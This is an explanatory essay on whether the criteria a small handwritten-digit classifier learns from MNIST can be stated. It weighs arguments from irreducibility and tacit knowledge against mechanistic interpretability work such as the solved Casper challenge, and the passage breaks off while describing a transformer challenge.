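# Can the criteria a neural network learns for recognising digits be understood?

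## What a digit classifier computes and what it would mean to know its criteria

A digit classifier is a program that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns an answer from 0 to 9. Banks use them to process cheques, and post offices use them to read addresses. People usually build one by training a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, on images that people have labelled. The trained network reads most digits correctly, and anyone with the file can look at every number in it. The network's criteria are the properties of an image on which its answer depends, and training does not supply a description of them that a person could apply or check.

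### The images

The standard dataset for this problem is MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale images of digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made it from collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that people recognise essentially all of its digits and that researchers widely consider it too easy for current work.

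MNIST mixes digits written by Census Bureau employees with digits written by high school students. Its creators scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, then placed it in a 28 × 28 frame with its centre of gravity in the middle. The exact procedure was later lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed it closely enough to trace each image back to its writer, and found a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Classifiers trained on correctly centred images do substantially worse on the standard test set, so performance depends on a shift that no reader of handwriting would list among the criteria for recognising a 3.

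### The network

The running example is a network from *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, with 0 for white and 1 for black. It uses these to compute 30 intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and uses those to compute 10 outputs, one per digit.

To compute a hidden unit, the program multiplies every pixel by a weight that belongs to that unit, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The outputs come from the hidden units in the same way. With x for the list of pixel values, h for the hidden units and a for the outputs, the whole network is two lines:

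h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

a = σ(W₂h + b₂)

Here W₁ is a 30 × 784 table of weights, W₂ is a 10 × 30 table of weights, and b₁ and b₂ hold the biases. The ten sums in the second line, before the sigmoid is applied, are called logits, and each is the score for one digit. Since σ increases with its input, the digit with the highest logit also has the highest output, and that digit is the network's answer.

The network has 23,860 adjustable numbers, or parameters: 784 × 30 = 23,520 weights and 30 biases in the first layer, and 30 × 10 = 300 weights and 10 biases in the second. A person could run it on one image with pencil and paper, with 23,820 multiplications, as many additions and forty look-ups in a table of σ. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) trains a smaller network, with two hidden layers of four units each and 3,210 parameters. This network reduces every image to four numbers before classifying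 it, and still gets more than 80% of digits right.

Training sets the parameters, which start at random values. For each training image, the desired output y(x) is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and 0 everywhere else. The cost C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y(x) − a‖² measures how far the actual outputs a are from the desired ones over n images. (The number of correct answers would be a more natural target, but it usually doesn't change when a weight changes slightly, so it can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight.) Backpropagation computes the slope of the cost with respect to every parameter, and the program moves each parameter a small step against its slope, replacing w with w − η ∂C/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The textbook's program estimates the slopes from ten images at a time. It goes through 50,000 training images thirty times, or 150,000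 steps, and then classifies about 95% of the test images correctly. Nothing in the procedure refers to strokes, loops or corners, and a second run from a different random start will generally end with different weights.

### Criteria that a person can state

Chris Budd, an applied mathematician at the University of Bath, has a small example of the kind of rule people would write for themselves. In *What is machine learning?* (2018), Budd sets out to tell a 3 from a 4 by two counts: X₁ is the number of straight pieces in the digit, and X₂ the number of places where lines cross. A 3 generally has neither, so it lies near the point (0,0). A 4 has three straight pieces and one crossing, so it lies near (3,1). Multiply each count by a weight, here 1 for both, add the results and subtract a threshold of 2:

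for the 3: (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) − 2 = −2

for the 4: (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) − 2 = 2

A result above zero means 4, and anything else means 3. The digit is therefore a 4 if it has more than two straight pieces and crossings in total. On a graph of the two counts, the line X₁ + X₂ = 2 runs between the two points. Data that a straight line can divide like this are called linearly separable. A perceptron, which is a single unit with an abrupt step in place of the sigmoid, does the sum, and training could find its weights and threshold. A person can apply this rule without a computer and can also see why it ought to work.

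The rule fails quickly on real handwriting. Someone in a hurry may draw the left side of a 4 as one curved stroke and put a straight downstroke through it. With one straight piece and one crossing, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the rule returns 3. Another person may write a 3 with a horizontal bar on top, then a diagonal, and leave a tiny loop where the pen turned in the middle. With two straight pieces and one crossing, the sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the rule returns 4. Different weights will not help, because if we plot each digit by its straight pieces and crossings, the awkward 3 at (2,1) is exactly halfway between the hurried 4 at (1,1) and an ordinary 4 at (3,1). Any straight line that has both 4s on one side has the 3 on that side too.

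Budd's article mentions the standard remedies of extracting more features or spreading the points out in a higher dimension. Either may make the rule work on these examples, but it would also make the rule longer, and it is hard to say in advance how long the rule would get for all ten digits. The American Mathematical Society's *Neural Nets and How They Learn* points out that people have no trouble with 2s and 4s whose strokes join up in different ways, the same variation that makes a count of crossings unreliable. The textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* starts from the intuition that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, and reports that attempts to make such rules precise end in a "morass of exceptions".

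The example starts from the counts X₁ and X₂, but these first have to be extracted from 784 grey values. That requires deciding how much a stroke may bend before it stops being straight, and whether a crossing counts if the pen left a gap of one pale pixel. Budd says that a statistical method, principal component analysis, usually does the extraction, but its features are weighted sums of pixel values, and no weighted sum of pixels counts crossings. The readable part of the rule therefore depends on a counting procedure that nobody has written down.

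This gap would close if each hidden unit detected a recognisable part of a digit. Neural Networks and Deep Learning supposes that four hidden units each respond to one piece of the outline of a 0, and that the output for 0 is high when all four are high. We could then say that the network classifies an image as a 0 if it has these four arcs in these four places. The textbook presents this as a heuristic and adds that a trained network need not work this way.

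### Five things that "understanding the network" can mean

People who say nobody understands such a network and people who reply that it is only arithmetic are often talking about different things. There are at least five worth distinguishing.

The exact function is the easiest to know. The two formulas and the 23,860 parameters fix the output for every possible image, including images that contain no digit. Neel Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that researchers know exactly what happens in a network "on a mathematical level" and lack only its meaning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists three sources of opacity, taken from Jenna Burrell: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Only scale and complexity apply to the digit network, because its 74-line program is public and a reader who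 has followed the formulas has the technical knowledge.

Why training produced this function and no other is a separate question. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports Anders Søgaard's distinction between training-opacity, which concerns why the parameters have the values they have, given the data, and inference-opacity, which concerns why a given input leads to a given output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Someone can know every step of gradient descent and still be unable to explain why 150,000 of those steps produce a network that recognises digits written by people whose handwriting was not in the training data.

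We can also ask why a network gave a particular answer. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) takes an MNIST image that a network labelled 7 and applies SHAP, a method that gives each pixel a share of the credit for the score. The result is a heatmap for that image alone, showing how much each pixel is supposed to have counted. The paper says this gives some insight into a single case, but not necessarily an account of how the learned function works as a whole.

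A short statement of the criteria would cover all images at once, describing the network as "more than two straight pieces and crossings" describes Budd's perceptron. A researcher could test the statement by asking someone who has never seen the network to apply it to new images, then comparing their answers with the network's. The statement must be short because the full list of parameters also reproduces every answer. No agreed length separates a statement of the criteria from a copy of the network, but 23,860 numbers are clearly too many for a person to hold in mind.

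The statement also has to match the network's mistakes. At its best the textbook's network got 9,542 of the 10,000 test images right, so a perfect description of how people write digits would disagree with it on the other 458 and would not describe its criteria. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), borrowing from David Marr's work on vision, distinguishes what-questions, which ask for the function from inputs to outputs that a system computes, from why-questions, which ask for the regularity in the surrounding world that makes that function appropriate. "A 4 has a crossing" is a claim about handwriting, so it describes the regularity and doesn't establish whether the network's answer depends on crossings. The half-pixel shift in MNIST shows that what is true of handwriting can differ from what a network's answers depend on.

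The last kind of knowledge is knowing which internal parts do what. Mechanistic interpretability aims at this, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for succinctly explaining a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. The parts may be single hidden units, combinations of units that together respond to some feature (a property of the input), or circuits in which several components carry out one computation. For the digit network, success would mean being able to say what each of the thirty hidden units does, or what combinations of them do if those turn out to be the natural parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets a high standard for such knowledge: it should let people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling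 the network more precisely.

Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A short rule might match the network's answers even though the network computes them differently. And even if someone described all thirty hidden units correctly, combining those descriptions through the 300 weights might still not produce a rule that a person could use.

### The premise

Introductions to the subject often claim, in some form, that mathematical analysis has not revealed the criteria. In the lecture behind his article, *Is a Mathematician a Robot?* (2018), Budd called deep networks "black boxes" and said that it is "very unclear how they are making decisions". *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* makes the milder claim that "we don't immediately have an explanation" of how the network works, because training found the weights automatically. The column from the American Mathematical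 Society goes further, saying that because no person chose the weights, nobody can say for sure what a given neuron does.

*Opening the black box* (Thomas, 2021) reports interviews about a research programme in Cambridge with mathematicians whose worries were partly different. Carola Schönlieb said that researchers do not understand why the results are so good or how the methods work. Peter Bartlett wanted to know why simple gradient methods reliably find good solutions to what should be very hard optimisation problems. A complete answer to his question about training might not make the criteria for a 3 any clearer.

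Mathematics gives the exact function the digit network computes and the gradients that training follows. By the universal approximation theorem, some network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, so a good digit classifier is not ruled out from the start. But none of this mathematics refers to anything a person would look for in a 3.

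The premise is that nobody has derived, from the network's formulas and parameters, a short statement of its criteria that people could apply to an image to get the network's answers. This is a claim about what analysis has achieved so far. It would be a stronger and separate claim to say that no such statement exists.

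## The view that no short statement of the criteria exists

Some people make the stronger claim that no short statement of the network's criteria exists, so more analysis will not produce one. They usually begin their argument with what they saw when they looked at the weights.

### What the weights look like

Each hidden unit in the digit network has one weight for every pixel, so its 784 weights form a 28 × 28 picture. The unit's weighted sum is large when ink falls where the weights are positive and not where they are negative. If a unit detected an arc or a bar, its picture should show one.

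Students often learn to expect a network to recognise digits by combining simpler features. The University of Oxford's lecture slides *Neural Networks* (2025) describe low layers that detect edges, higher layers that detect curves and loops, and a last layer that recognises whole digits.

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, looked for such parts in a small teaching network for digits. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), she displayed the weights of its hidden units and found nothing like the steps a person might list, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed oval. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a lesson in an online mathematics series, reports a similar result. Its network has two hidden layers of 16 units each and 13,002 parameters, and classifies about 96% of new images correctly. 3Blue1Brown had hoped that the first hidden layer would pick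 up edges and the second would pick up loops and lines. In the trained network, the weights into the first hidden layer look "almost random", apart from some loose blobs. When given an image of pure noise, the network classifies it as a 5 with high confidence.

Part of this randomness is left over from the random weights that training starts with. Backpropagation changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If a pixel is white in every training image, with a value of 0, as pixels in the corners of MNIST images are, its weights keep their starting values. These weights don't affect the answer for an ordinary digit, which has no ink in the corners. An image of noise does have ink there, so they may contribute to answers like the confident 5.

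That cannot account for the middle of the picture, where the ink is, and there the view has better support. 3Blue1Brown points out that nothing in the training procedure uses the fact that some pixels are next to each other. If the 784 pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, nobody could see a digit in any of them. But the procedure treats all pixel positions alike, so the network would learn the shuffled digits as well as the ordinary ones, apart from differences caused by its random starting weights. A person could not describe the shuffled 3s in terms of strokes. The weights could still come to reflect the strokes in ordinary images without any built-in preference for them, but there is no reason to assume that they will.

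In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Michael Nielsen is more cautious than the people who cite such pictures. He calls the network's performance "somewhat mysterious" and asks whether we can find the principles by which it classifies digits, but he doesn't say that no such principles exist. He also raises the possibility that artificial intelligence will arrive and we will understand neither it nor the brain.

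### Why publishing the code does not help

The three kinds of opacity listed earlier also come from Burrell's article, and they call for different remedies. If a company keeps its program secret, a regulator can demand the code or send in an auditor. If the people affected cannot read code, teaching can change that. The remaining kind comes from scale and complexity, and Burrell traced it to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and human reasoning, which works with a few meaningful factors.

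This last kind of opacity remains after full disclosure because no fact is missing. A reader of the digit network's file might learn that the weight from pixel 300 to hidden unit 12 is 0.8, and that the weight from unit 12 to the output for 3 is −1.1. Both facts are exact, but nobody would give either as a reason for calling something a 3. A person could not combine them with the other 23,858 numbers into such a reason either.

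The problem grows in proportion to the size of the network. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into fine categories such as breeds of dog, has over 60 million weights. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist who builds tools for looking inside such networks, says in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* that claiming some understanding of AlexNet would require some understanding of all those numbers. One also can't look up just the few weights that matter for a given question. Pierre Baldi, a machine learning researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, compares this to asking where the brain stores the first digit of your phone number. He says the digit is probably spread over a bunch of synapses, near the ones for the other digits, rather than held in a particular sequence of bits.

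Hod Lipson, a roboticist quoted in the same article, thinks the obstacle may be what the numbers represent. He imagines an alien whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour. The alien could answer every question honestly and still fail to convey what it sees, because its listeners have no words for the distinctions it draws. Lipson's alien does have concepts, though, and the two sides disagree partly about whether a digit network has anything comparable.

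### From weak cues to a long description

The pictures and the parameter counts suggest this view, and a further argument for it starts from people's long failure to write down rules for recognising things. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who established backpropagation as a way to train networks, made this argument in a 2018 interview with Wired. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

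Digits are easier to recognise than pedestrians, and Neural Networks and Deep Learning gives some idea of how well simple rules work on them. One of its baselines uses only the darkness of an image. A 2 generally uses more ink than a 1, so the program computes the average darkness of each digit and picks the closest, which gets 22.25% of the 10,000 test images right. Nielsen says it is easy to find other ideas that score between 20% and 50%, and that with somewhat more work one can pass 50%. For much higher scores he uses learning algorithms. A support vector machine, a standard method that here classifies a new image by weighted comparisons with stored training images, scores 94.35% with its default settings and can exceed 98.5% with tuning. It too learns a very long list of numbers. Nielsen chose these baselines for comparison, so they set no upper limit on what a short rule can do, but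 they fit the pattern Hinton described.

Learned classifiers succeed where short rules fail because they add up many weak cues. Suppose a program has to tell 3s from 8s, and each cue points to the right digit 55% of the time. If the cues err independently, a majority vote of 101 of them is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. Pixels in handwriting do not err independently, since one stroke darkens several neighbouring pixels, so the real gain is smaller. Still, the sums inside the digit network are votes of roughly this kind, with unequal weights and an intermediate round of voting.

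A classifier like this has no decisive cue. Removing any one of its 1,001 cues changes hardly any answers, and keeping only the best ten lowers accuracy towards chance. A faithful description would therefore have to list most of the cues with their weights. The network's file already contains such a list, so on this view a faithful description would be about as long as the network.

According to Nautilus, Zachary Lipton, a critic of the whole idea of interpretability, argued that one purpose of machine learning is to build models that draw on more features than any person could consciously consider. He said that demanding interpretability could hold such models back, and that researchers with enormous datasets may simply trust empirical success. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician, says in Scientific American that people cannot put some things into words, and that a complicated phenomenon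 may have no neat description.

### Computational irreducibility

In an essay on ChatGPT, Stephen Wolfram (2023), a physicist and the creator of Mathematica, asks whether we can say "mathematically" how a digit network with 2,190 units makes its distinctions, and answers "Not really." He also says that we currently have no way to give a narrative description of what a larger network does to tell cats from dogs. He offers two possible explanations. Nobody may yet have worked out the science that would let us summarise such a network, or the network may be computationally irreducible, which means that there is no general way to find out what it does except by tracing every step.

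For a planet alone with its star, a formula gives the planet's position in a thousand years without working through the days in between. A calculation with a shortcut like this is reducible. Wolfram has argued for decades that many very simple programs have no such shortcut, and that the only way to learn what they do after a million steps is to run all million steps.

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) argues for irreducibility, based on experiments with systems much simpler than neural networks. One of these systems is a grid of black and white cells whose top row has a single black cell. Each position in the rows below uses one of two fixed rules, which determine the cell's colour from the three nearest cells in the previous row. The choice of rule at each position corresponds to the weights in a neural network. Training changes the rule at one random position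 at a time and keeps each change unless it makes the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps.

The procedure reached the goal easily, in different ways on different runs. A few of the results were simple, but most seemed to Wolfram merely to "happen to work", through intricate behaviour that no engineer would have designed. He shows that a person can build a simple solution by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but notes that random mutation will not normally find it. In a harder test, he trained a grid to compute a simple mathematical function. After 50,000 mutations it came close, again without any mechanism he could identify.

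He compares the outcome to a wall built from stones found lying around. If we ask why the wall has its particular pattern, the only answer is that these were the stones available. As he sees it, training picks up pieces of complicated computation that happen to fit the task, so we should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of the result. He also thinks a system has to be reducible for people to understand it, and he doubts that reducible systems could match the successes of machine learning.

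If he is right, we should expect the failure to describe the digit network, and better tools will not end it. But his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. The experiments show that the trained grids look complicated and that their inventor could not find a mechanism in them. He writes that the processes inside them are ones "we can expect to be" irreducible. He is extrapolating from his earlier work on simple programs, and this doesn't prove irreducibility for any particular grid, let alone for a network that reads digits.

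Irreducibility also may not fit the digit network well, because it concerns calculations with many steps that can't be skipped. This network has only two steps, each a set of weighted sums followed by σ, so there is little to skip. Whatever makes it hard to describe must come from the number of weights and the way they work together. A grid that runs for 50 rows is a better model of a very deep network than of this one.

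Wolfram himself says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut does exist, and he credits these pockets with making science possible. For example, nobody can follow the motions of all the molecules in a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves smoothly enough for people to describe it with laws. Trained networks should have such pockets too, but he doubts whether they coincide with anything we want to know. A regularity in a network's overall activity, something like a brain wave, might be no help in explaining why the network classified an image as a 3.

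### People cannot say how they read digits either

People who hold this view often add that we expect more of the network than of ourselves. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that no fixed recipe with adjustable settings could produce every possible version of the letter "a". Readers recognise the letter in typefaces that seem to have no stroke in common, including ones they have never seen before. Digits vary in the same way. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others write it without one.

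The reasons people give may not be the real ones. In the Wired interview, Hinton said that hiring someone depends partly on gut feelings, and that asking people to explain such a decision forces them to make up a story. Wolfram notes that someone asked why a picture shows a cat may mention pointy ears, but this hardly explains how they recognised it. In Scientific American, Mallat says that a doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis, but that it takes twenty years to make a good doctor because the information isn't in books. In the same article, Baldi advises worrying less about black boxes, since everyone trusts a brain without knowing how it works.

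This ease depends on a large amount of neural machinery. According to Neural Networks and Deep Learning, the primary visual cortex has 140 million neurons in each hemisphere, with tens of billions of connections, and it is only the first of several areas involved in seeing. Nautilus mentions a well-known dictum that nobody may ever find a model of human vision simpler than human vision itself. If that is true of the best reader of digits we know, then anyone who expects a short description of an artificial reader needs to explain why.

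The comparison makes the view more plausible but cannot prove it. Native English speakers put adjectives in the right order, and although most cannot state the rule, linguists have written down much of it. So a skill may have a description even if the people who have the skill cannot give one. Networks are also far easier to study than brains. A researcher can run the digit network a million times on images that differ in one pixel, or switch a hidden unit off and on again, neither of which is practical with a human reader.

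Hofstadter's point about the letter "a" also applies less to this network than it seems to, because it depends on the endless variety of shapes that people will accept. The digit network works on a grid of fixed size and learned from digits that were already scaled and centred, and 3Blue1Brown warns that its own network gets confused by digits that are too big, too small or off centre. The network's criteria therefore need not cover everything that people can read. A network that takes noise for a 5 is also not relying on the same tacit knowledge as we are, so people's limited ability to explain how they read is little evidence about how well somebody could explain how the network does.

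### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that failing to find a short statement does not show that none exists. Most of the failures cited in the argument were also attempts to write rules for digits. Very few people have tried to write rules for one particular network's answers, which a statement of its criteria would have to do. Hinton's remark about pedestrians concerns the task, and Wolfram's own experiment shows that training can miss a simple solution to a task. A network might also solve a messy task in an orderly way.

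Researchers have found short criteria inside opaque systems. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee when it swerved at a bridge and he had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American, he tested the network's responses to many kinds of images before he found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass. Nautilus describes a network that answers questions about pictures by looking at one small patch at a time. Dhruv Batra's group asked it whether a window had drapes and recorded where it looked. It went to the bottom of the picture without looking for a window and stopped if it found a bed, presumably because windows with drapes were often in bedrooms in the pictures it had learned from.

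Nautilus also describes an older case that resembles Wolfram's wall of stones. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a trial-and-error search to design an electronic circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, even though some of the components it needed were not connected to the rest. After several experiments, Thompson found that those components affected their neighbours through slight electromagnetic interference. The circuit failed when he copied the layout to other components or even changed the temperature. No engineer would have designed it that way, but the surprising part of the mechanism can be explained in one sentence.

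Defenders of the view can accept all three findings, because each identifies a cue that mattered but none would let a person reproduce the system's answers. To steer like Pomerleau's network, a person would also need to know what counted as grass in the camera image and how far to turn the wheel for a given amount of grass on the left. Nobody has written down the procedure for identifying grass, just as nobody had written down how to count crossings in Budd's rule for 3s and 4s. Two of the discoveries also came after failures or odd behaviour showed the researchers where to look. A network that reads 95% of digits correctly provides fewer such hints.

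A second objection accepts that the description is long but denies that this makes it unintelligible. Neural Networks and Deep Learning has a good example in its account of perceptrons, units whose output jumps abruptly from 0 to 1. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of −2 and −2, and a bias of 3. Its sum is 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and −1 when both are, so it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. Engineers call this a NAND gate and can build any logical function from copies of it. Five such perceptrons are enough to add two binary digits. A longer chain that adds 32-digit binary numbers has hundreds of weights, nearly all of them −2. Its function is hard to see from the weights, but can be described simply as addition. Someone who wants more detail can follow the addition one digit at a time, without ever holding all the weights in mind.

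The same book describes a hypothetical face detector built in this way. The question of whether an image shows a face breaks down into questions about an eye at the top left, a nose in the middle and so on. The eye question breaks down into questions about an eyebrow, lashes and an iris, and this continues until single units can compute the answers from pixels. The full description would be enormous, but a person could read it at any level, much as they would a long computer program.

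People who hold this view reply that the adder and the face detector were designed by people, whereas there is no reason to expect training to produce parts that people would recognise. The pictures from Burrell and 3Blue1Brown suggest that in small digit networks it doesn't. When someone does report a recognisable part, they may have read it into the network. Yosinski found a unit in a photograph classifier that seemed to respond to faces. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds models from readable rules, asks in Nautilus how anyone can be certain that the unit is really detecting faces, when a complex model allows many explanations and people may choose the one they like. Yosinski's toolkit can generate the image that activates a given unit most strongly, and for some units the image resembles a ghostly version of the expected object. But the toolkit produces these pictures only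 with an added constraint that favours natural-looking images, and without it the result is often static noise.

This reply is a strong argument against labelling units carelessly. It doesn't show that the network lacks natural parts, because those parts might be combinations of units, which a picture of one unit's weights would not reveal.

The length of the description supports the view less than it seems to, because a criterion that combines many weak cues can still be short to state. The darkness baseline depends on all 784 pixels, each a very weak cue, and its criterion is "see how much ink there is". Many cues need a long description only if no simple pattern connects them. The argument from weak cues relies on the assumption that there is no such pattern, and the evidence for that is again that the weights look patternless to people who print them out.

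The number of parameters in a network is also not a good measure of how much there is to say about it. Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to a limited set of levels and found that it still computed its function, so some of the digits in a network's file are unnecessary. 3Blue1Brown's network reads digits about as well as Nielsen's with little more than half as many parameters. The claim that a faithful description must be as long as the network is therefore false if we take it literally. Those who hold this view can still say that the description would be too long for a person to use, but that requires a standard of simplicity, which researchers do not share. At a workshop that Nautilus reports on, a panel more or less agreed that an interpretable model has to be simple, but could not agree whether the simplest model has the fewest features, draws the sharpest distinctions or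 is the smallest program.

Some people who accept that trained weights are hard to summarise have looked for a short description elsewhere. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, for example, look for it in how a network learns. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher, suggests in Nautilus that our understanding may take the form it does in evolutionary biology, closer to Darwin's *Origin of Species* than to Newton's *Principia*. We would then have a growing catalogue of mechanisms and the circumstances that produce them, rather than a single law. That would be real knowledge, but it would not tell anyone how to apply the network's criteria to a new image.

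The best remaining reply from those who hold this view is based on retraining. Wolfram observes that different runs generally end with different weights and about the same performance, and that each solution behaves at least slightly differently from the others. Two networks trained on the same images of digits will therefore give different answers to some badly written digits. A statement of what the networks have in common could not match both of them on those images. To match either one, it would have to include something peculiar to that run. These peculiarities came from random starting weights and a random order of training images, so it is hard to see why they should have a short description. A critic can set aside the disputed images and ask only for a statement of what the networks share. That statement would cover less than the criteria of either network, but it might well be short.

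## The view that the criteria can be recovered by taking the network apart

Burrell and 3Blue1Brown looked at the weights of single hidden units and found nothing they could name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think this is too early to stop. They also record what the units do on thousands of images, look for groups of units that work together, and alter parts of the network to see which answers change. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) compare this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, borrowing the comparison from Chris Olah, who did much of the early research.

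Like a trained network, a compiled program is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader, yet a patient engineer can work out what it does. But the program's numbers came from readable source code that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the digit network. A fair test of the method would train a network on labels produced by a definite rule, then ask researchers who do not know the rule to recover it by taking the network apart.

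### Casper's secret rule

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set such a test. He thought that people in the field mostly chose networks and tasks they already expected to be able to explain. He made up a rule that splits the MNIST images about evenly into two classes, trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, and published the network without the rule. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so it uses the same weights at every position. Casper named the classes 0 and 1, but these names do not refer to digits. The network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. His hints included a picture of a handwritten 1 and the fact that the rule could be stated in one sentence.

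Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge, starting from the output. The network computes its two logits from a layer of 200 hidden units, and only the difference between the logits affects the answer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore subtracted one logit's 200 weights from the other's, which showed how strongly each unit pushes the answer towards class 1.

Next they ran the MNIST images through the network and recorded the 200 values for each one, which made each image a point in a 200-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points spread out most, and two directions accounted for about 90% of the spread. Plotted along those two directions, the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms, so class 1 seemed to contain two different kinds of image.

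To find out what the arms stood for, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated images that activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, as Yosinski's toolkit does. The results for the principal directions were unclear. For the single units, most of the pictures showed either a slanting 1 or its negative, with light and dark swapped. The units whose pictures showed a 1 moved points along one arm, and those whose pictures showed a negative 1 moved them along the other. When they put Casper's hint image on the plot, it landed at the far end of an arm. The real image furthest along the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them, so they inverted the hint image, and the result fit the direction of that arm.

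They concluded that 48 of the units were "1" detectors, 31 were "anti-1" detectors and the remaining 121 did nothing. If either group responds strongly enough, the network outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0.

To turn this into a rule about images, they measured similarity by multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the products. With x for an image and c for the hint, the similarity to the 1 minus the similarity to the anti-1 is

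Σxc − Σx(1 − c) = 2Σx(c − ½)

so a single number, s = Σx(c − ½), shows where an image lies between the two. With x in grey levels from 0 to 255 and c scaled to run from 0 to 1, trial and error gave cut-offs of −17,305 and −7,762. An image with s between them is in class 0, and any other image is in class 1. That puts about 17,000 images close to the 1, about 14,000 close to the anti-1 and about 29,000 in the middle. The rule gives the same answer as the network for 96.2% of images, where always giving the same answer would match about half.

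According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, his rule used the L1 distance from the hint image, which is the sum of |x − c| over all pixels. Images at a small or large distance were in class 1, and images at a medium distance were in class 0. This rule is almost the same as one based on s. With both images on a scale from 0 to 1, |x − c| is x where the hint is white (c = 0) and 1 − x where it is black (c = 1). Both equal c − 2x(c − ½), so the total distance is a constant minus 2s. The two measures can differ only because some of the hint's pixels are grey.

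### Tests of the explanation

Rudin's doubt about the supposed face detector applies equally to a "1" detector. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn responded by changing the units' values and observing the effect. They first set the anti-1 detectors to zero, which made the network put almost everything in class 1, because these detectors push the answer towards class 0 when they are at rest and setting them to zero removed that push. They then replaced each unit's value with the lowest value it has on any image. Without the anti-1 detectors, the network did no better than chance on images close to the anti-1, while removing the "1" detectors hardly affected its accuracy on those images. On images close to the 1, the effects were reversed.

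Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which swaps values inside the network that, according to the explanation being tested, should not affect its answers. If 121 units do nothing, each can take the value it had for some other image. If a "1" detector registers only how similar an image is to the hint, it can take its value from an image with nearly the same score. When the detector should be inactive, it can take its value from any other image for which it should be inactive. The test makes all these swaps at once and counts how many answers stay the same. In this network, 93% to 94% of answers stayed the same, as long as the replacement images had scores within about 1% of the original.

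The recovered rule disagrees with the network on only 3.8% of images, probably because of the network's own mistakes. The network disagrees with Casper's labels on 4.4% of the test set, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought these errors plausibly accounted for the gap. If so, the recovered rule is the one behind the labels, and the network's criteria are that rule plus some departures from it that nobody has described.

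The rule is also longer than it sounds, because its one sentence relies on a picture made up of 784 grey values. Still, a person with the hint image, the two cut-offs and a calculator could apply it to a new image, which nobody can say of a criterion for 3s.

Casper counts the result as a clear win, since the network had developed a coherent solution and he had not picked it for being easy to explain. But his rule, which he had tried not to make too simple, fitted into one sentence, and the solvers knew this from his hints. In ordinary digit recognition, the labels come from people who can read, and no one-sentence rule produces them. Casper also regrets giving the hint image, because it allowed one person to find the rule by playing with the network, without looking inside it. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded anyway. Several other people who tried the challenges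 got stuck, but he calls both challenges "completely toy".

### The challenge with an asterisk

Casper's other challenge used a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to sort pairs of whole numbers, x and y, into two classes. Casper trained it on half of the pairs, and it classified 97.27% of the other half correctly. His rule for assigning the classes kept a running total. For example, the total went up by 3 if x² was less than 200√y and down by 2 if y² was less than 600√x, and a later step used the remainder after dividing a power of x by 8. The class depended on whether the final total was below zero.

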